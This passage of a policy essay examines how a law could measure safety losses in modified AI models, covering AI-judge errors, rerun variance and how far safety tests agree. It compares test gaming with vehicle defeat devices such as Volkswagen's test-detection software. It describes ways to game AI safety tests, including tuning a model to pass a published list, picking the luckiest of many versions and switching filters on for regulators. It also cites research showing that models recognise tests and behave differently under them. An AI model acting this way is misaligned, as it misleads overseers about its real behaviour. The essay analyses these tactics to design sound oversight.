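| | True rate | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
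| Original model | 5% | 4.5% | 4.75% | 9.25% |
| Hospital model | 8% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 11.8% |
| Difference | 3 points | | | 2.55 points |

More than half of the answers that the judge flags for the original model are false alarms. Both measured rates are much too high, but the false alarms nearly cancel out when the two rates are compared. Under a fixed ceiling, nothing offsets them, so with a ceiling of 10%, the hospital model would fail with a measured rate of 11.8%, although its true rate is 8%.

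The measured rate is the false-alarm rate plus the true rate multiplied by the gap between the judge's detection and false-alarm rates. Here that gap is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so a true difference of three points is measured as 2.55. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to convert a safety threshold into the rate that an imperfect judge should report. A ceiling of 10% becomes 13.5%, and by the same logic a five-point margin becomes 4.25. A regulator who kept the limit at five measured points would allow a true rise of almost six.

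The tester can also estimate the true rates by subtracting the false alarms and dividing by 0.85, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. This restores the three-point difference but widens the interval. With separate sets of 5,000 requests, the interval is about 1.6 to 4.4 points, so the hospital can still prove its case. With sets of 500, it is about −1.5 to 7.5 points.

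These figures assume that the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice, people have to estimate those rates by grading some answers by hand, and Feng and colleagues tighten the threshold to allow for the remaining uncertainty. In one of their examples, people grade 100 answers and the judge grades 10,000. If only 5% of answers are harmful, 100 answers will contain about five harmful ones, far too few to show whether the judge catches 90% or 70% of them. People would have to grade about 2,000 answers to find 100 harmful ones, which would be enough to estimate the judge's catch rate to within roughly six percentage points.

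The judge may also make different mistakes on the two models. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of the original model's safe answers but 8% of the hospital model's, perhaps because of their clinical language. The hospital model's measured rate would then be 14.6%, an apparent rise of 5.3 points, and the hospital would exceed the margin because of its model's writing style. People should therefore grade a sample of answers from each model, not just from the original.

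### How good judges are in practice

The invented judge is good by the standards of recent studies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on answers to Chinese requests whose harmful purpose was disguised. The judges caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. With the judge that caught the most unsafe answers, a true rise of three points would appear as a rise of about 1.5 points. Most of the judges disagreed with the reference grades much less often when the requests were plainly worded, which is a reason to keep plain and disguised requests separate in a legal test.

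*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion after comparing four judges with 6,642 human grades: on average, the judges did little better than chance. However, people graded only answers that another judge, the one used for StrongREJECT scores, had already marked as harmful. Easy cases, such as plain refusals, were largely missing, so the result doesn't measure a judge's error rate on ordinary test answers. It does show that a second judge is a poor check on the first. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

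The wording of a judge model's instructions affects safety scores about as much as the choice of judge model. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and gave them to the same judge model. DeepSeek V3's rate varied by 24.2 points across the versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by 2.1. To define a limit, a law would have to specify the judge model's exact instructions as well as the model itself.

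Comparing two rates removes some of this variation. When *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) replaced one judge with another, the overall rate of unsafe answers from a Gemini model rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, but a difference between two versions of the requests fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. Comparisons between unrelated models are less stable. In Zhang's results, the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 ranged from 5.0 to 15.3 points, depending on the instructions. A modified model usually resembles its original more than those two resemble each other, so the gap between it and its original should be steadier, but it may still vary by more than a point.

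### Asking the same question again

Chat models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models 20 times each, at several temperatures. Each answer was judged a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, and the verdict varied for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict for that request 92.5% of the time.

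Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a word and then everything after it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed in identical reruns at this setting. The changes mostly cancelled out, but the study's main measure, a gap between two rates, still moved by one to six points. The study calls this range a "measured resolution floor". A regulator would need to measure the floor for its own test before setting a margin, because a margin smaller than the floor would punish some modifiers by chance.

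Testers can make a safety score more precise by repeating each request. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of how often a model fails on a given request stabilize after about 20 to 50 tries. But asking 500 requests ten times each is less informative than asking 5,000 different ones. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical methods for AI evaluation, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all similar questions. Repetition can make estimates of performance on the fixed set very precise. Estimates for all similar questions also depend on which questions the tester happened to pick, and some models that differ clearly on the fixed set can't be told apart on the wider one. A legal limit is presumably about harmful requests in general, so testing against it requires many different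 requests.

The law would also have to specify how to count repeated answers. If a model's average rate of harmful answers to a request is 2%, someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated 50 requests 100 times each and counted a request as a failure if any answer to it was harmful. The failure rate was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the scoring method. Counting any harmful answer as a failure is realistic for a downloaded model, because a user can repeat a request many times. The average rate is better for comparing two models, though, because a single grading error in 100 answers can't decide the result.

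Training also adds variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on the same harmless data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one version answered 73% of harmful requests and another 82%. For liability purposes, most of this gap is a real difference between two products, though random variation in the answers also contributed. A modifier therefore can't rely on someone else's test of a model trained the same way and has to test the exact file it intends to publish.

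### Whether different safety tests agree

The choice of which safety test to name in a law would matter less if all the tests gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues, who benchmarked harmless and harmful modifications of 21 models, measured how closely increases in the StrongREJECT score correlated with increases on three other tests. The correlations were 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

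These correlations are moderate, so scores on the tests tend to rise and fall together. But a correlation of 0.54 means, roughly, that one test accounts for only 29% of the variation in the other. A modification that is clearly harmful on one test could look mild on another. The figures also come from a collection that includes many severe modifications, on which tests should agree fairly easily. Agreement may well be lower for small losses close to a legal margin. A five-point margin on one test therefore can't be assumed to suit another, and a statute or licence would have to name the test and its version.

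### When a refusal rate is not a measure of harm

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two judges agreed on whether an answer was a refusal in 97.9% of cases for one model and 99.3% for another. They agreed far less on whether an answer was harmful, scoring 0.47 and 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A regulator has to choose between refusal, which testers can measure consistently, and harmfulness, which is what the law is about.

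A model that doesn't refuse a request may still give a useless answer. Some of the scoring methods in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gave high marks to incoherent text that contained words from the request. A tester should therefore also check a modified model's general ability, and one exam may be enough. Hossain and colleagues found that when a model's score on their main exam fell by at least 10%, its scores in areas such as coding and mathematics usually fell by at least 10% too.

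Even a coherent answer may do little harm. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of their models' answers to requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning made the Mistral model's answers more toxic on average. The Llama model also complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers hardly changed. Human grading doesn't fully solve the problem either. The human graders for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked attempts to comply as harmful even if the instructions would have failed in practice.

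A modification can also improve a model but worsen its safety score. This can happen if the modification fixes needless refusals, such as a refusal to explain how to kill a frozen program, and the tester's list includes such questions. The tester should move them to a separate set of harmless requests. Without that set, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Pairing is a practical way to combine the two measures. A judge can find the requests that the original model refused and the modified model answered, and people with relevant expertise can then read only those answers. In the hospital's example there are 20, which a doctor could read in an afternoon. If 15 were harmless, the apparent rise of three points would disappear, because the five requests on which the hospital's model became safer would offset the five remaining harmful answers.

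### Which kinds of harm a tester can measure

Some harms are much easier to measure than others, partly because checking an answer can itself be dangerous.

| Kind of harm | What a tester can establish | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and hate speech | Whether the text is abusive, by reading it | Borderline cases |
| Cybercrime | Whether code works, by running it on an isolated machine | Defenders may need the same code |
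| Chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model refuses | Trying out the instructions would be dangerous |
| Copyright | Whether the model reproduced a protected text | Paraphrases and short extracts |
| Manipulation | Little from single questions | Effects build up over long conversations |

Cybersecurity has fairly mature tests, but the evaluation of manipulation is at an early stage, according to *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The MLCommons benchmark excludes hazards that need repeated interaction.

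Copyright is the least suitable subject for a numerical limit. Rewording the judge's instructions changed Zhang's copyright results by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests, 3.5 for cybercrime and none for harassment. Copyright requests also received the least consistent verdicts in Larsen's experiment. A regulator could make the overall score much steadier by leaving copyright out, and copyright owners have their own legal remedies.

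For weapons, a tester can count refusals and ask cleared experts whether an answer looks useful, but can't safely confirm that it would work. This is tolerable if the law treats any detailed answer as a loss of protection, since few people have a legitimate need for one from a general chat model. The small number of test requests is a bigger problem. Only 56 of Zhang's 400 requests covered chemical and biological subjects. If each model received a separate set of 56, a rise from 5% to 8% would have a confidence interval from about −6 to 12 points. To show that a modifier stayed within a five-point margin for weapons alone, a tester would need experts to write about 1,200 weapons requests per model, or somewhat fewer if both models received the same ones.

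## Do fixed tests invite gaming?

If a law specifies the test requests, judge and scoring instructions, everyone faces the same standard, but modifiers also know exactly what they have to pass. Emissions regulators have had this problem for decades. Vehicle makers knew the laboratory driving cycle in advance, second by second, and several built engines that ran clean during the test but polluted much more on the road.

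### The 1998 truck engine settlements

In October 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled US government charges that they had sold 1.3 million engines with defeat devices. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the seven held 95% of the US market.

The official emissions test lasted 20 minutes and simulated stop-and-go driving in town (Heavy Duty Trucking, 1998). Injecting fuel earlier can make a diesel engine more efficient, but the fuel then burns hotter and produces more nitrogen oxides. In notices published on GovInfo, the government alleged that the engines' software used one injection timing on the test and another in actual use. The difference mattered most at steady highway speeds, which the test hardly covered. The limit was 4 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour (a unit of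 work), and EPA alleged that highway emissions reached 10 grams, according to Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers*. In 1998 alone, the engines emitted 1.3 million tons more nitrogen oxides than they should have, as much as an extra 65 million cars would emit.

The companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in civil penalties, but denied breaking the law. In Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, they complained that EPA had known about their engine controls for years and had approved the test. Margo Oge, who ran the agency's office for vehicle pollution, replied that EPA had found out only in 1997, after one company's engine failed a test and her staff examined it more rigorously and started measuring trucks on the road. She said none of the makers had disclosed the devices.

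The makers' complaint had some merit. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions* (2000), a House committee later called EPA "grossly negligent" in regulating diesel engines because the agency had not fixed a test that it had reason to think was inadequate. As early as 1972, EPA staff had reasoned in an internal memorandum that makers would design for the official test, and that the agency could hardly blame them if the test measured the wrong things.

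### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were being tested, which goes further than exploiting a gap in the test. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues used engine software and leaked technical documents to work out how the cars did this.

In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published speed profile. The main American test takes 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the profile sets the speed at every moment, it also sets how far the car should have travelled by that moment. Volkswagen's software stored an upper and a lower limit on that distance for up to seven profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. For example, if cars on one of these tests always cover between 5 and 6 kilometres in the first ten minutes, a car that has covered 9 kilometres by then cannot be taking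 that test.

The software kept the engine in its clean mode at the start of every drive, in case the car was being tested. Once the driving no longer matched any stored test profile, the software switched to the settings for ordinary driving. The detection didn't have to be precise, because mistaking an ordinary drive for a test only meant a few minutes of clean driving. In 2014, some versions also began to check the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers.

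Contag and his co-authors wrote a program to look for this logic in 926 software files and found it in 406. In 247 of those, they confirmed that the switch changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation, one of the main controls on nitrogen oxides.

### How road measurements exposed the cars

A small road study exposed the cars before anyone had read their software. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable equipment. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, they drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, and two of the three also had laboratory tests at the state regulator. The contract was worth about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

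On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). After American regulators pressed the company for an explanation, it admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests (DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*).

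EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected. The smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount and the larger ones up to nine times. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

### Recognising a test and exploiting what it leaves out

The truck engines and the Volkswagens both polluted less in the test than on the road, but a regulator needs different methods to catch them. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested. An engine maker that wants to save fuel on the highway doesn't need to detect the test if the test never includes a long highway drive. It can tune the engine for low emissions in the conditions the test covers and for low fuel use everywhere else.

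Some devices fall between the two. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X began cleaning its nitrogen oxide catalyst less often 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The timer didn't identify any particular test, but the European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler denied that its diesels detected tests. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines polluted more with the air conditioning on, when official tests were run with it off. More recently, ICCT's *VW defeat devices* described two Mercedes models whose emissions controls appeared to weaken at outside temperatures around 12 °C, which is colder than the European laboratory test.

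The English and EU courts disagree about how much gaming of tests the law forbids, but the practical difference between exploiting a test's omissions and recognising the test is just as important. A regulator can address omissions by testing more conditions, but a product that recognises tests may recognise the new ones too.

### What regulators changed

The 1998 settlements required most of the makers to pass a second laboratory test at steady speeds and to meet "not-to-exceed" limits in real-world operation. Navistar had to take part in a programme that measured engines already in use. According to Kappanna (2015), in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*, a lasting result of the settlements was standards for trucks in use as well as for new engines.

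After the Volkswagen case, EPA made its tests less predictable. It could already test cars under any reasonably expected conditions, and in September 2015 it told manufacturers in writing that it would add evaluations designed to find defeat devices (Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015)). Officials declined to tell manufacturers what they were.

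Europe moved part of the approval test onto public roads, a change it had been preparing before the scandal. ICCT (2014) had already analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a drive in real traffic with portable equipment on board. The route and the traffic vary, so software has no fixed distance profile to match. But the law allows cars to emit more on the road than in the laboratory, where the limit for diesels is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The first tolerance factor, 2.1, allowed 168 milligrams on the road, and from 2020 a factor of 1.43 allowed new models about 114.

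EU countries must also check vehicles that are already on the market. Since 2020, each country has had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered the year before. A maker that passes the approval test can therefore still be caught later.

### How far the gap closed

After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving, and about 90% exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory. On average, they emitted more than six times the limit, according to a University of Michigan account.

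The German motoring club ADAC found that the first cars approved under the road test emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxide on average than Euro 6 diesels approved before the test applied. But the road test covers only a set range of temperatures and altitudes, and a car may still be dirtier outside that range.

The clearest figures for trucks come from the settlements, which required emissions at steady speeds to fall from as much as 10 grams to 6 by the end of 1998, and all emissions to fall to 2.5 grams by October 2002. Cooke (2026), in *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack*, credits the stricter truck rules that followed the scandal with large reductions in soot and nitrogen oxides. Those rules both lowered the limits and improved the tests, so the reductions don't show how much the improved tests achieved alone.

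Wider testing did not end the practice. In January 2024 the engine maker Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlements, agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. The government alleged that about 630,000 Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices, and that about 330,000 newer ones had undisclosed emission software. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing.

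### Passing a published set of requests

A published list of harmful requests is much easier to prepare for than a laboratory driving test. Someone could produce a version of the unrestricted model that refuses nearly everything on the list and answers nearly everything else. The model wouldn't have to detect the test. Like the truck engines, it would behave well in the conditions the test covered.

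A tester can expose this by sending unpublished requests. The tester should also send them to the original model, because the new requests may be harder than the published ones. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Harmful answers, published requests | Harmful answers, unpublished requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| Hospital model | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
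| Unrestricted model, prepared for the test | 6% | 90% | 84 points |

A hundred unpublished requests would be plenty to reveal an 84-point gap. Such a gap is also good evidence of purpose, since ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to preserve a model's safety behavior only on the exact requests on a regulator's list. Small gaps are much weaker evidence, because sampling error alone can produce them.

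A milder version can happen without bad faith. Suppose the games studio follows the usual advice and mixes examples of proper refusals into its training data. If it takes the examples from the published test because they are easy to find, its model will improve more on that test than on other harmful requests, and the studio may believe it has repaired the model.

Choosing among several versions has a similar effect. Suppose a modifier trains 20 versions, each of which would answer 11% of harmful requests in general, six points more than the original model. The modifier tests each version on 500 requests and publishes the one that answers the fewest. If the 20 results vary independently, chance alone will bring the lowest result down to about 8.4%, and the published version will appear to be well within a five-point margin. Using the same 500 requests for every version would reduce the effect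 but not remove it.

AI developers already select for public tests in this way. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tried 27 model variants on a popular chatbot ranking before it released Llama 4. Safety research has a related problem. The tamper-resistant models that Casper and colleagues reviewed often did much worse in outside tests than in their developers' own. The developers may not have meant to cheat, but they had improved their methods against attacks they already knew.

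### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the logic that detected emissions tests and choose its distance limits. A language model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because test requests often look artificial.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

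A model's ability to recognise a legal test matters only if it changes the model's answers, and there is evidence that it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. When the researchers altered how much the models reasoned this way, the behaviour changed accordingly. The experiment concerned deception by leading models, not refusals in small modified ones, so the size of the effect on a harmful-answer rate is unknown.

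Comparing a modified model with its original gives only partial protection. If both models become more cautious when a request looks like a test, both scores will be too low, and the difference between them may be too small. The hospital might measure a rise of three points when the rise in ordinary use is six. Unlike in any of the vehicle cases, nobody would have cheated, so a rule based on purpose would clear the hospital. A rule based on measured loss would ideally catch the extra three points, but the test would have missed them.

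Software around a model can also recognise tests, just as Volkswagen's software did. The operator of the unfiltered deployment could switch the filter on whenever a request came from the regulator's account or matched the published list. The system would then answer 1% of harmful requests when inspected and 5% when used by customers.

### Which remedies work against which problem

Unpublished test requests help most against models prepared for a known list. They do little to keep a model from detecting that it is being tested, because a new harmful question can still look like a test. To make detection harder, testers need requests that resemble what people really send, with ordinary spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and a believable reason for asking.

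| Problem | Vehicle example | Counterpart in AI | Most useful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test leaves out normal conditions | Truck engines at highway speed | Refusals survive mainly on the published requests | Unpublished requests, paraphrases, other languages |
| The product recognises the test | Volkswagen's distance limits | A model or filter is stricter when a request looks like a test | Realistic requests, sent anonymously |

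A regulator can keep its test requests secret more easily when a model's weights are published, because it can run the model on its own computers without the modifier seeing the requests. With an online service, every request goes to the operator, who can store it and prepare for the next test, so the regulator would have to replace its requests regularly. It would also have to reveal them if it took a modifier to court, since a defendant needs to see the evidence.

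Anonymous testing suits online services well because an operator can't easily prepare for a request from an ordinary customer account. Vehicle researchers do something similar with remote sensing, using roadside instruments to measure the exhaust of passing cars. Manufacturers can't prepare a car for a measurement taken during an ordinary journey. The TRUE Initiative's *Determination of Real-World Emissions from Passenger Vehicles Using Remote Sensing Data* (2018) describes one such programme.

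Paraphrasing or translating existing test requests takes less work than writing new ones. It can catch a model that has learned only the wording of the listed requests, but not one that refuses everything on the listed subjects and answers questions about other crimes. Translation also tests the model in languages that people normally use but an English test omits. However, AI judges may grade some languages less accurately than others, so people would need to check a sample of the grades in each language.

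Training records can show whether somebody prepared a model for a test. If the test's published requests appear in the training data, the model's score on them is nearly worthless, whatever the modifier intended. Records of discarded versions would reveal whether a modifier had trained 20 models and kept the one that happened to score best. But records can't show whether a model accidentally learned to recognise tests.

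Inspecting the product itself is harder for AI than for cars. Contag and colleagues hoped that automated analysis of software would fill the gap left by dynamometer testing. UC San Diego quoted one of them as saying, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." They could find distance limits in Volkswagen's software because engineers had written them as separate tables of numbers. Model weights contain no such tables. An inspector can read a filter's code and see when it switches itself off, but testing remains the main source of evidence about the model itself.

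### Fair notice and secret tests

Making a test harder to game also makes it harder for an honest modifier to know whether it has complied. The hospital can run a published test before it releases its model. If the regulator uses secret requests, the hospital can only estimate its result, and thousands of people may have downloaded the weights before it learns that it broke the law. The truck engine makers complained about this, since they had passed the only test they knew about and then paid for emissions it didn't measure.

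Contag and colleagues explain that public, standardised test conditions let an independent party check a vehicle fairly and openly, but also let a manufacturer cheat. No choice of test removes this conflict completely, though a regulator can publish the rule while keeping the test questions secret.

The European road test is a good model for this. The law specifies the permitted temperatures, the kinds of road and the tolerance factor, but leaves the exact route and traffic open. An AI regulator could publish the categories of harm, the number of requests in each, the languages, the judge's instructions and the margin, and withhold only the requests themselves. Each year it could release the set it has just retired, so that modifiers can practise on real examples of about the right difficulty.

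A wider margin for the secret test would serve the same purpose as the tolerance factor. If the law allowed a rise of five points on the retired requests and eight on the secret ones, the hospital, up by three points on the retired requests, would have some protection against an unlucky result on the secret ones. The fiction model, up by 15, would probably fail both tests, and an unrestricted model prepared for the retired set would far exceed the limit on the secret one. A careful cheat could still keep the rise just under five points on the retired requests and let it reach seven on all others, but that model would be much less dangerous than one that answers nearly everything outside the retired set.

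A regulator could also offer to test models before release and report only whether they pass. It would have to limit the number of attempts, because otherwise a modifier could keep submitting slightly different versions until one passed by luck, and the results would gradually reveal what the secret test contains. Two or three attempts a year would be enough for a hospital but inconvenient for a hobbyist who publishes a new model every week.

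Penalties can reflect how much notice the modifier had. If a model passes the retired requests, which are public, but narrowly fails the secret ones, it would be fair to order the modifier to repair or withdraw it, but not to impose a fine. A much worse result on the secret requests suggests that the modifier trained the model on the public ones. A fine could then be fair, because the modifier would know it had done this even without seeing the secret requests.

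## Which impairments are excused, and who must prove it?

If the definition of a defeat device had no exceptions, it would outlaw many sensible designs. A cold engine, for example, may need different settings for a few moments to start. Vehicle law therefore excuses some reductions in emission control, and it usually requires the manufacturer to show that an excuse applies. An AI rule would need similar exceptions, because some people have good reasons to weaken a model's safeguards by more than any ordinary margin would allow.

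### The exceptions in American and EU law

For heavy-duty engines, eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* gives four exceptions. Article 5(2) of the EU's Regulation 715/2007 has counterparts to three of them.

| Reason for the weaker control | American heavy-duty rule | EU Article 5(2) |
|---|---|---|
| The official test already covers the conditions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Protection from damage or accident | Allowed if the vehicle needs it | Allowed if the engine needs it and safe driving does too |
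| Starting the engine | Allowed, but only as far as starting requires | The same |
| Emergency response | Allowed for engines in emergency vehicles | No exception |

The exception for conditions included in the test makes sense because emissions under those conditions already count towards the result. A maker that lets emissions rise during hard acceleration in the test has to offset the increase elsewhere in the test. Similarly, if an AI test included German requests, a model that refused less often in German would score worse.

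The exception for emergency vehicles is narrow. EPA's *Heavy-Duty Highway Program* (2012) introduced it so that a fault in the emission controls, such as a clogged particulate trap or an empty tank of exhaust fluid, would not cut the power of an ambulance or fire engine on a call. The maker must show that the engine is for an emergency vehicle and that emergency work requires the change.

The EU's highest court read the engine-protection exception strictly in *GSMB Invest*, the case about the Volkswagen Caddy's temperature window. The argument for the window was that recirculating exhaust in the cold leaves deposits, which can clog parts and eventually damage the engine. The Court held that gradual clogging is ordinary wear, and that the exception covers only an immediate risk of damage that would endanger someone driving the car. The English judge later read the exception the same way.

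The Court also held that a device can't qualify for the exception if it has to operate for most of the year in normal driving. Otherwise the exception would apply more often than the ban. The same reasoning rules out excusing an AI model's lost refusals as a side effect of useful training, because most fine-tuning could be excused that way. It is better to allow for ordinary losses in the margin, which sets a numerical limit, and to reserve excuses for unusual work.

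### Disclosure before approval

American manufacturers must disclose their auxiliary emission control devices when they apply for a certificate. Counsel Stack's *§ 86.1809-12 Prohibition of defeat devices* also requires carmakers to submit an engineering evaluation showing that emissions don't jump at any point between 20 and 86 °F. If EPA suspects that a heavy-duty engine has a defeat device, its manufacturer must explain the calibrations, algorithms and strategies used during and outside the test, according to the text published by J. J. Keller (2024). It must also satisfy the agency that nothing weakens the emission controls in normal use, unless an exception applies.

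Requiring disclosure means the argument happens before anyone buys the product. It also makes concealment itself an offence, which was part of the government's case against Cummins. But approval doesn't prove that a device is lawful, as the Caddy's temperature window showed.

No regulator could approve every modified model before release, but it could require anyone who publishes one to post a short statement with it, saying which safeguards the changes were likely to weaken, why, and what a safety test found. A modifier who later offered an excuse missing from the statement would be less believable.

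### EPA's "reasonable basis" policy

People who sell or fit car parts don't normally need a certificate from EPA. Since 1974 the agency has instead promised restraint towards anyone with a reasonable basis for believing that a change won't worsen emissions. The current version is a memorandum from the agency's then head of enforcement. Bodine (2020), in *EPA Tampering Policy*, listed six ways to document such a basis:

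- The work restores the part to the design that EPA certified.
- A new exhaust-treatment system replaces an old one that is out of warranty, and tests show that it will last at least half the vehicle's regulatory life.
- The work adds a treatment system to a vehicle that never had one.
- Tests on an identically altered vehicle show that it will meet the standards for its full regulatory life.
- EPA has certified the part.
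- California's air regulator has exempted the part from the state's own ban.

The documents must exist before the work or the sale. A seller may rely on the part manufacturer's tests, but these should use the worst case among the vehicles the part is meant for. The altered vehicle should also perform the same outside the test as during it. This requirement is meant to exclude parts that are clean only in the laboratory.

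EPA compares a mechanic's finished work with the vehicle's certified design, not its condition on arrival. A mechanic who receives a truck that someone else has tampered with can restore the part or decline the job. This approach supports using the original maker's release as the baseline when several people modify an AI model in turn.

EPA's policy offers less protection than a true safe harbour, which shields anyone who follows set steps. The policy doesn't bind EPA, and the agency won't review a seller's evidence in advance, but missing documents don't prove a violation. The policy also excludes changes to a vehicle's diagnostic system, even if emissions stay the same, because that system is needed to detect later failures. An AI rule could treat an online service's misuse logs the same way.

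In July 2026, EPA (2026) accepted the testing programme of the Specialty Equipment Market Association (SEMA), a trade body for the parts industry, as an alternative to California's. The agency complained that California takes 12 to 18 months to approve a part. A state spokesperson put the average at 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026). The law firm thinks the change adds little to existing policy, and notes that EPA can still examine individual cases.

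A trade body could also test modified models, and would probably be quicker than a government office. But an AI trade body would have the same conflict of interest as SEMA, which now certifies its own members' products, so the regulator should retest a sample of the models the trade body passes.

Roberto (2026) reported in *California streamlines aftermarket emissions part approvals* that a new California law addresses delays by letting companies sell parts conditionally while the state finishes its technical review. This would be a bad idea for downloadable weights, because a company can stop selling a part that fails the review but can't take back copies of a model.

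### The dispute over converted racing cars

Amateur racers often buy an ordinary car, strip it, add a roll cage and take it to the track on a trailer. Some also remove the emission controls. The question of whether the Clean Air Act allows this arose when the US government sued Gear Box Z, which sold parts for disabling those controls.

The Act defines a motor vehicle as one "designed for" carrying people or property on a street or highway. SEMA's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Specialty Equipment Market Association in Support of Defendant* (2021) argued that a car rebuilt for the track no longer fits this definition, because Congress did not write "originally designed". Past statements also supported this reading. In a 1970 debate, a congressman asked whether the Act would cover vehicles "modified for" organised racing, and a sponsor of the bill said no. In 2015 EPA proposed a rule against such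 conversions, then dropped it after protests and wrote that it had "no interest" in cars permanently converted for sanctioned racing.

The government replied that the design of the certified vehicle matters, not its later use. Congress had expressly excluded vehicles "used solely for competition" from the definition of nonroad vehicles, such as off-road motorcycles, but not from the definition of a motor vehicle. SEMA answered that the second definition didn't need an express exclusion because a racing car is not built for the street, and that it would be absurd for Congress to let people convert forklifts for racing but not cars.

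EPA's better argument was practical. The agency uses its discretion not to pursue owners who can show that they drive a converted car only in competition. But many sellers label their products "competition only" and can't show where any of them went. SEMA itself estimated that the whole country had 195,000 active race cars, while EPA had found more than 550,000 diesel pickups with their controls removed, so most of those trucks can't have been racing.

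The two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The government argued that, even if the law exempted racing, the seller would have to prove that its parts ended up on race cars. SEMA objected that the government must prove its whole case, including that the seller knew or should have known the parts were for road vehicles. EPA can demand sales records and has five years to seek penalties, whereas most parts companies are small.

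The main question, whether the law allows road cars to be converted for racing, is unsettled. The Arizona court granted an injunction against Gear Box Z but declined to rule on racing cars (SEMA News, *Update on SEMA's Legal Fight Against EPA Overreach*, 2021). A challenge in Washington failed because the parts makers lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case (Morgan Lewis, *DC Circuit Denies Standing to Aftermarket Parts Manufacturers Challenging EPA Tampering Rules*, 2022). A bill to legalise conversions passed a House committee by 33 votes to 20 in December 2017 (The Shop, *RPM Act Passes Committee, Headed to the House*), but a later version failed in the Congress that ended in January 2023 (Hagerty, *Pro-motorsports RPM Act fails to pass 117th Congress*). Bodine's policy does not cover converted cars.

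The case for excusing an entire use is weaker for AI than for racing. An inspector can recognize a race car by its roll cage and trailer, but researchers and fraudsters download the same model file. An excuse for research should therefore depend on who can get the model, because a "research only" label would be about as ineffective as a "competition only" label.

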